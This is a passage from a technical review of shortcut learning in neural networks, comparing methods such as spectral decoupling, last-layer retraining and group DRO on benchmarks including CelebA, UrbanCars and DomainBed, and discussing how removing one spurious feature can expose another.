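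Cautious combination fails when the candidate goals are directly opposed. Filan imagines a person who has always wanted a high bank balance. All the past evidence also fits the goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Beyond that length, whatever improves the outcome under one goal worsens it under the other, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong replies that human preferences do not usually reverse for no reason, and that people would reject such a reversal if asked. A system could therefore give such goals little weight. But this answer depends on assumptions about which extensions are natural, and Armstrong describes cautious combination as a placeholder for a fuller method.

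Thomas and Eli, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, welcome the focus on changed data but object that finding the right reward function does not make a deep network pursue it. The CoinRun result partly answers this objection, because training on R₁ did lead the agent to turn back for the coin. This worked because the moved coins broke the correlation between the coin and the right-hand end. If the new levels had contained another correlation, such as a coin that was always next to a monster, the agent could have learned to seek monsters and still earned full reward under R₁.

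## How the methods compare with strong baselines

Researchers who propose a training method usually also run the plain training they compare it with. If they tune plain training poorly, the method's gain looks larger than it is. Results on BAR, the dataset of activities photographed in typical places, show how much this matters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setup | Plain training | Method | Accuracy with the method |
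|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, in-distribution validation | 35.3 | Feature sieve | 65.8 |
| ResNet-18, validation on test images | 51.9 | Feature sieve | 72.1 |
| Frozen ResNet-50, small classifier | 62.0 | Spectral decoupling | 64.3 |
| Frozen ResNet-50, small classifier | 62.0 | Gradient penalty, typical predictor | 64.4 |

The plain training results differ by up to 27 percentage points, while the methods' results differ by up to 8. The feature sieve gained 30 points over the weakest baseline, and the two penalties each gained about 2 points over the strongest baseline.

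The last two rows come from Teney and colleagues, who trained a two-layer classifier on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. Tiwari and Shenoy used a smaller pretrained network and trained its main layers too. Either difference could explain Teney and colleagues' stronger baseline. A larger network may start with better features, and freezing it prevents training from replacing features that represent people with features that represent places. Neither paper tests the two explanations separately.

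The two baselines for the feature sieve are also hard to compare. The 51.9% has the same mean and standard deviation as a result that Teney and colleagues cite from the paper that introduced BAR, so Tiwari and Shenoy probably took it from there. The choice of validation data may therefore not be the only reason for the drop to 35.3%. Tiwari and Shenoy also list the 64.4% for the gradient penalty among results that used no shifted validation data, although Teney and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test set. The feature sieve beats that result by 1.4 points, which is less than the sieve's standard deviation of 1.8.

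The feature sieve may still help, since it beat the frozen ResNet-50 with a smaller network. Measuring how much it helps would require tuning both the sieve and plain training on the same network with the same validation data.

### Independent tests of spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling has had more outside testing than most of these methods. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared it with plain training and six other methods, using the same network architecture for all methods on each dataset. For every method, they searched the same learning rates and weight decays, then the method's own settings. They kept the settings with the best unbiased accuracy on validation data. On CelebA, unbiased accuracy is the average accuracy over the four combinations of hair color and gender.

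| Dataset | Plain training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair color | 80.3 | 88.6 |
| Biased MNIST (digits with seven shortcuts) | 42.0 | 41.3 |
| GQA-OOD (questions about photographs) | 44.8 | 46.9 |

The gain on GQA-OOD could be chance. Shrestha and colleagues ran each method only once on that dataset and on CelebA, and they tuned two extra hyperparameters for spectral decoupling, trying six values for each. The gain on CelebA is larger, but the accuracy for each group makes it look less like the result of a change in features.

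| Method | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women | Women's odds of the answer "blond", relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 42.8 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 6.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 73.3 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 6.1 |
| Group DRO | 80.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 1.7 |

Spectral decoupling raised accuracy for blond men, but also for blond women, for whom the gender shortcut already gives the right answer. Accuracy fell for people who aren't blond. A network would produce the same pattern if it answered "blond" more often without relying any less on gender.

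The last column, calculated from the other four, separates these two effects. It compares the odds that the network answers "blond" for women and for men, where the odds are p/(1 − p) if it gives that answer for a share p of a group. After plain training, these odds were 6.7 times as high for blond women as for blond men, and 6.1 times as high for non-blond women as for non-blond men. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 6.4. With spectral decoupling the mean was almost the same, so the network seems to have relied on gender about as much as before. Group DRO, which uses gender labels in training, had nearly the same unbiased accuracy as spectral decoupling (88.5%) but lowered the mean to 1.7.

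Most of the gain therefore seems to come from setting a separate logit target for each class, which can correct for the small number of blond faces. Shrestha and colleagues used the targets from the original CelebA experiment and tuned only the penalty's strength. They similarly concluded that the methods in general tilted predictions toward one class at the expense of the other.

### Results when the image source changes

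DomainBed is a benchmark for networks trained on several sources of images and tested on a source left out of training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced it, found that no algorithm beat plain training by a significant margin when all conditions were equal. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) reports DomainBed results for spectral decoupling with a ResNet-18. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) repeats these figures and adds some for a ResNet-50. Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had no reason to favor spectral decoupling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

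| Dataset (what changes) | ResNet-18, plain | ResNet-18, penalty | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (style) | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| VLCS (photo collection) | 75.8 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Office-Home (style) | 60.6 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Terra Incognita (camera location) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet (style) | 35.3 | 36.3 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| Average | 58.1 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 63.9 |

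With the ResNet-18, spectral decoupling had a higher average than the 20 other existing methods in the comparison, including invariant risk minimization (56.6%) and group DRO (57.1%). This is good evidence because every method got 20 random combinations of settings, repeated three times, and the settings were chosen using only validation images from the training sources. Spectral decoupling helped on all three datasets where the style changes, with both networks. On Terra Incognita, which shows wild animals at different camera locations, the gain disappeared with the larger network.

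Changes to plain training can matter as much as the penalty. With different settings and a smaller search, plain training of a ResNet-50 averaged 64.2%, slightly above the average for spectral decoupling in the table. Adding SWAD, which averages the weights from many training steps, raised this to 66.9%. On PACS, the ResNet-18 with the penalty only matched the 82.0% that Teney and colleagues got from plain training, although their result benefited somewhat from test data.

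These datasets also have no planted shortcut, so the results don't show that spectral decoupling stops a network from using a particular shortcut. Like the results on medical images, they support it as a modest general improvement.

Other methods have had fewer neutral tests. Pagliardini and colleagues tested the gradient penalty while proposing D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis while proposing ACE. Benoit and colleagues, who were not proposing a competing method, found that D-BAT and DivDis often did well on Waterbirds but had mixed results on Office-Home.

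### Tuning on data that break the shortcut

When features are completely correlated, researchers can tell which one a network uses by testing it on images that break the shortcut, but not by testing it on in-distribution validation data. Tuning on the shortcut-breaking images therefore uses information that the training data lack.

If someone trains a network with 36 different settings and one happens to produce a network that uses shape instead of color, that network will have higher accuracy than the others on validation images with random colors. Picking it amounts to using labels from the changed source to choose among 36 predictors, even if the paper describes a method that trains a single model. Tuning can also guide the training itself, as it did for the feature sieve on colored digits.

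Tuning also affects comparisons under partial correlation. Shrestha and colleagues define a validation score that can give more or less weight to rare groups,

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α,

where p_g is the share of examples in group g and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. At α = 1, the groups count in proportion to their size, as in ordinary validation data. At α = 0 they count equally, and below zero the rarest groups count most.

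On CelebA, the choice of group weights α can reverse the ranking of two methods. With equal weights, average accuracy is 88.6% for spectral decoupling and 80.3% for plain training. When groups are weighted by their share of the training data, the same group accuracies average about 93% for spectral decoupling and 95% for plain training, because blond men make up less than 1% of the faces. Someone with only ordinary validation data would therefore choose plain training.

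Shrestha and colleagues also trained nine networks per method with different learning rates and weight decays, and chose among them using values of α from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men depended most on α for three methods that use gender labels in training, including group DRO. The two methods whose accuracy depended least on α did no better than plain training.

Rankings changed in other comparisons too. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA results, Just Train Twice beat plain training when tuned with group labels but fell behind it without them, while spectral decoupling stayed ahead. On BAR, a reweighting method called Learning from Failure scored 63.0% with shifted validation data and 48.2% without, compared with 60.9% for plain training after self-supervised pretraining. Tiwari and Shenoy point out that researchers evaluating reweighting methods on BAR typically add about 1% of contradicting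 images from the test set to the training data; such comparisons no longer test complete correlation.

Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) studied methods that push image networks to rely on shape instead of texture. Accuracy on unfamiliar images varied widely between training runs, and even between points in one run with similar validation scores, so a different stopping rule could reverse the order of two methods. In statistical tests on repeated runs, the methods did not significantly outperform plain training.

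Tuning on shifted data is reasonable if a designer will have such data in practice. But the baseline should then have the same data, which can be used for more than choosing a learning rate.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use a small amount of such data to correct a network trained in the standard way, a method they call deep feature reweighting.

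1. Train a network normally on the full training set.
2. Collect a small set of labeled examples in which every combination of label and shortcut value is equally common.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new linear classifier on the balanced set.

For example, suppose one hidden unit is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and another is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If the last layer gives them weights of 3 and 1, a waterbird on land gets a score of −3 + 1 = −2, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so retraining the last layer moves the background's weight toward zero and keeps a positive weight on the bird. The network then classifies the waterbird correctly, although its features haven't changed.

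This works only if the network has learned to recognize the bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, and tested them on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against a plain gray background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
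|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When the background was removed, every network recognized the birds about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for an image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. So the networks had learned the intended feature, but the background outweighed it when the two conflicted.

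The network trained on gray backgrounds reached only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the one trained with a 95% correlation. It could not have learned from its training images that waterbirds appear on water. Low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore be partly due to errors caused by unfamiliar backgrounds, as well as reliance on the shortcut.

The networks that reached 94.0% under complete correlation started from ImageNet weights, which already help to recognize birds, so this result may not show that features survive when no example contradicts the shortcut.

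The two-part collages are a stricter test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on images with a zero or one in the top half. The bottom half held the feature the networks were meant to learn, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks misclassified essentially every image in the worst group, where the halves conflicted.

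Blacking out the top half was an unreliable test of what the networks had learned about the bottom half, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero and a network could classify the blank area as a one. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a linear classifier to the last convolutional layer, using balanced data. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, this classifier recovered the bottom feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When they always agreed, it still did well if the bottom half showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck.

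The examples that contradicted the shortcut were enough for the networks to learn the harder feature, even at 1% of the training data. Without these examples, what the networks learned depended on how much harder that feature was than the shortcut.

### Underweighted and missing features

If a network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, reweighting the existing features can improve predictions without learning new ones below the last layer. Whitening, Project and Probe, and the gradient penalty on frozen features all work this way. Spectral decoupling can act on the whole network, but its clearest theoretical advantage also comes from reweighting features. More elaborate feature learning may add little here. When Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer on CivilComments, features from ordinary training did as well as those from feature-augmented training.

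Reweighting can do little if the network has not learned the feature, as was largely true of the photograph in the completely correlated collages. The feature sieve and Yunis's weight projection address this case, as does the gradient penalty when it is used to train whole networks on pixels. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE also address it, but they need unlabeled images in which the features conflict. Bonsai and feature-augmented training can learn new features too, but they depend on the first network's mistakes, so they are better suited to partial correlation.

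Last-layer retraining has limits even when the feature is present. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. It also needs examples labeled with both the class and the shortcut to build a balanced set, so the designer must already know the shortcut.

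When a balanced set of examples is available, retraining the last layer on it is a quick check before trying a more complicated method. If the retrained classifier does nearly as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut, the original network had already learned the intended feature. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the balanced set may be too small or the network may encode the feature in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

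## When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Retraining the last layer on balanced data works only for shortcuts the designer knows about. Many other methods don't need this knowledge because they push the network away from whichever feature is easiest to learn. If that feature is a shortcut, the network learns the next easiest one, which may be another shortcut, since nothing in the loss favors the intended feature.

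### An example with three features

Suppose every training photograph of a cow or camel contains three features that each predict the label perfectly. From simplest to most complex, they are the background color, a watermark, and the animal's shape. The network is meant to use only the shape, but with standard training it uses the background color.

A method such as the feature sieve erases the easiest feature, here the background, and the network then relies on the watermark instead. Accuracy on photographs with random backgrounds rises from chance to 100%, so the method seems to have worked, but accuracy on photographs with random watermarks falls from 100% to chance. Erasing the watermark as well would make the network rely on the shape, and erasing a third feature would remove the shape. The designer therefore needs to know how many features to erase, or have test data that show when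 to stop.

Training two predictors would, at best, give one that uses the background and one that uses the watermark. Neither would use the shape, so even oracle selection would fail. Three predictors could cover all three features, but the third might instead rely on another part of the watermark. Similarly, the classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained in sequence kept relying on new pixels of the digit. Disagreement penalties also have a problem with only two classes, because at least two of any three predictors must give the same answer.

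The training data cannot determine which feature is intended. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves how this limits accuracy on photographs in which the watermark and the shape indicate different labels. A classifier's accuracy if the shape is the intended feature and its accuracy if the watermark is always add up to 100%, so a classifier that gets 90% of these photographs right in the first case gets 10% right in the second.

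### UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

Most test sets in this literature have one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced two test sets for studying several shortcuts at once. The title refers to an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

In UrbanCars, each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two correlations are independent, so both shortcuts contradict the label in only 0.25% of training images.

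Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls below its in-distribution level when the background alone, the object alone, or both contradict the label. The table gives these drops in percentage points for ResNet-50 networks.

| Method | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
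| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The clearest trade-offs came from methods that used labels for only one of the shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested four such methods with each kind of label. In all eight cases, the drop for the unlabeled shortcut grew, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. The largest increase came from discarding images until the groups defined by the object labels were equal in size, which raised the background drop from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

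Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples its first model gets wrong, so its effect depends on which shortcut that model has learned. After one epoch (one pass through the data), a plainly trained network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. This explains why one epoch of initial training helped mainly with the background shortcut and two epochs helped mainly with the object shortcut.

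Spectral decoupling is the only existing method in the table that acts on feature selection. Group DRO, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure reweight groups or examples, and CutMix changes the images. Spectral decoupling cut the object drop by two thirds and left the background drop almost unchanged, so reducing reliance on one shortcut did not noticeably increase reliance on the other. Li and colleagues did not test the feature sieve, gradient penalties or disagreement training. Their results are strong evidence that reweighting can make a second shortcut more harmful, but they provide little evidence about most of the methods designed to counteract simplicity bias.

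ImageNet-W tests an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, which lowered a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The watermark also raised carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web.

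They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with several methods and measured its reliance on watermarks, texture and background. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on stylized images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But it also increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, possibly because altering the texture left the watermark intact or made it stand out more. Spectral decoupling changed each measure by less than a point, though in this setup it could only reweight existing features. Li and colleagues counted any increase over plain training as amplification. Several of the increases on cartons were only 2 points, or one photograph, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

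Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on shared features. One layer learns from unaltered images, and each of the others learns from images altered to target one shortcut, for example by swapping the background. A separate classifier predicts which alteration a test image resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this gave the smallest accuracy drops for the background shortcut and for both shortcuts together. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on all three shortcuts compared with plain training. The designer must know the types of shortcut in advance but doesn't need to label them in individual images.

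### Why removing one shortcut exposes another

The drop for the second shortcut can be larger even if the network does not give that shortcut more weight. Alavi explains why with a linear model in which each feature adds its strength to the correct answer's score when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it contradicts the label. The model is right if the total is positive. Training on copies of the images with a shortcut randomized reduces that shortcut's contribution to zero.

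Suppose the shape has strength 1, the watermark 2 and the background 4. Unlike the network in the earlier example, this model uses all three features from the start. The table gives the score for the correct answer.

| Features that contradict the label | No shortcut removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Watermark only | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Background and watermark | −5 | −1 | 1 |

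Removing the background corrects the errors on unusual backgrounds but creates new errors on unusual watermarks, even though the watermark's strength stays at 2. The new errors appear because the background had supported the right answer on photographs with unusual watermarks. In general, removing a shortcut of strength s causes errors in a group it supported if the group's score was positive but no greater than s.

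The worst score in each column improves, from −5 to −1 and then to 1. Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, even when some groups do worse. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern: in all eight cases where a method used labels for only one shortcut, the drop when both shortcuts contradicted the label was smaller than with plain training. A designer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the model makes no errors once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the shape had strength 3, removing only the background would be enough.

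Alavi tested the theory on images of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images. Plain training gave 99.2% in-distribution accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. Randomizing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. When Alavi randomized a shortcut that had supported the correct label while another shortcut still contradicted that label, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. In a version with eight shortcuts, randomizing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four contradicted the label.

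The effect was smaller with a pretrained network and bird photographs that contained both a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images with unusual watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. With eight shortcuts, randomizing any one rarely changed the network's answer because the others outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five networks, while measuring changes in the logits revealed all eight in every network. A swap test that measures only accuracy could miss shortcuts in the same way.

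Alavi's training method, PEEL, finds shortcuts by editing images and measuring how much the logits change, and then trains on the edited images. A version that proposes edits based on the network's mistakes reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. But that version chose its edits from a library that already contained the right ones. When an image generator made the edits instead, accuracy fell to 72.0%. In the bird experiment, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the background edits also accidentally replaced the bird without changing its label.

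### Tests on language and vision-language models

Most work on shortcuts in vision-language models measures existing shortcuts without testing whether suppressing one strengthens another. *Chimera* (2025), for example, separates several shortcuts that these models use to answer questions about diagrams. It estimates that recalling facts instead of reading the diagram has an effect of about 5%.

*CogBias* (2026) comes closer to testing the trade-off. It gave three language models instructions intended to reduce cognitive biases. Average accuracy rose by 7.7 points on questions about the illusion of control but fell by 21.0 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The instructions may have interfered with rules of thumb that helped with the discounting questions. The study involved no training, so it is weak evidence about what determines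 which features networks learn.

Alavi also trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, which contains sentence pairs where shared words are misleading. Training with all 12 kinds of rewritten sentence raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Three methods that selected among the rewrites reached 62.3% to 62.8%, so trying to identify the harmful shortcuts gave no advantage here.

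The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that standard evaluations can confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts without showing that it uses relevant features. A model that had switched to an unknown shortcut would still pass these evaluations.

### The case for relying on many shortcuts

Having several shortcuts can also help. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that a model is more robust if it relies a little on each of many shortcuts, because different shortcuts tend to fail on different examples.

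The idea came from averaging the weights of a pretrained CLIP model with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Mean accuracy on five altered versions of ImageNet was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. The averaged model also correctly classified many images that both of the others got wrong.

For example, suppose two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The table gives the models' scores for a dog with brown fur standing on grass.

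| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model is wrong because its shortcut outweighs the shape. The average is right because the two shortcuts point to different wrong answers.

Suppose that in new photographs the background and fur each point to one of the three animals at random. Either model alone is right only when its shortcut points to the correct animal, which happens a third of the time. The average is wrong only when both shortcuts point to the same wrong animal. This has probability 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9, so averaging raises accuracy from 33% to 78%.

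The calculation depends on several conditions:

- **The shortcuts have to fail independently.** If background and fur always pointed to the same animal, the average would be right only a third of the time. Independence is unlikely when one cause changes several features at once. For example, X-rays from a new hospital may differ in both their markers and their borders.
- **The models have to use the intended feature.** Without the shape, two random shortcuts would still give 33% accuracy after averaging, if ties are broken at random.
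- **The models need similar confidence.** If the scores of the fur model were three times as large, camel would beat dog by 1.8 to 1.6 in the combined total. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were overconfident on altered images. Fine-tuning with two standard techniques that reduce overconfidence, label smoothing and Mixup, raised the averaged model's accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%.

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on digits with 32 colored patches, each a shortcut. When the shortcuts had a 70% chance of breaking, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. At 90%, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging gave only 29.3%. With only one shortcut, averaging helped little because both networks learned it.

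The same arithmetic helps explain the UrbanCars results. A network trained the standard way lost 15.3 points of accuracy when only the background contradicted the label and 11.2 when only the object did, but 69.2 when both did. When one shortcut failed, the other partly made up for it. Relying on both is reasonable for average accuracy if they rarely fail together, but it does little for worst-group accuracy.

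Language models have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers wrote examples with several cues that all suggest "follows", such as shared words and a shorter second sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent with the models' reasoning mode on. Guessing would give 33%.

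| Model | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.3 | 63.4 |

Some of this decline may come from the labels. In the five-cue set, a third of the examples are labeled "neither" only because the first sentence does not give a person's gender and the second uses "he". Many readers would assume that "he" refers to that person, so it is debatable whether "follows" is a mistake.

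### When the simple feature is the right one

Methods that push networks toward complex features are based on the assumption that the simpler ones are shortcuts. Marty and colleagues treat training as compression, a search for the shortest description of the labels. Their account predicts that whether the assumption is correct can depend on the amount of data.

If a rule has length L and needs D extra bits per label because it predicts imperfectly, then a longer but more accurate rule 2 becomes cheaper than rule 1 when the number of examples N satisfies

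N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Marty and colleagues estimate L from how much data a network needs to learn a rule. They train networks on increasing amounts of data, measure how much worse each one predicts the next examples than the final network does, and add up these differences. A rule is simple in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

The task is to tell images of handwritten digits 0–4 from those of 5–9. The images come from two environments in which the colors have opposite meanings. A watermark identifies the environment, so a network that memorizes the watermarks can combine them with color to predict the label. This fails in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, but shape still predicts the label there.

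Suppose a rule based on color alone is right 75% of the time and takes 100 bits, one based on shape is right 85% of the time and takes 1,000 bits, and one that combines color with the watermark is always right but takes 10,000 bits. These lengths are made up for illustration. The table gives the total description length in bits, with the shortest in bold.

| Training examples | Color | Shape | Color and watermark |
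|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **911** | 1,610 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,213 | **7,098** | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 16,326 | 13,197 | **10,000** |

Shape gives the shortest description when there are between about 4,500 and 14,800 examples. With less data, the network would use a shortcut that is too simple, and with more data, one that is too complex.

Marty and colleagues tested the two transitions separately. In the first experiment, color predicted the correct label 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks relied on color when the dataset was small and on shape when it was larger. In the second, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and color was useless without the watermark. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. Using more watermark patterns delayed this change, as the theory predicts.

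The theory predicts sudden switches between features, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near each transition. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, because estimating the length of a rule requires training many networks from scratch. Real features may also be harder to separate than color, shape and watermarks.

The account suggests that limiting the training data can sometimes improve robustness, by leaving too little data for a network to learn a complex shortcut. It also suggests that pretraining can help by shortening the rule for the intended feature, so that a network adopts it with less data.

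In this example, a method that always favors complexity could help or hurt, depending on the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, steering the network away from color could lead it to shape. With 10,000, plain training already uses shape, and a push toward complexity would favor the watermarks. Suppressing whichever feature the network currently relies on would instead send it back to color, which has the next shortest description. With 20,000, the goal is to move the network toward a simpler feature, so penalizing simplicity would make the problem worse.
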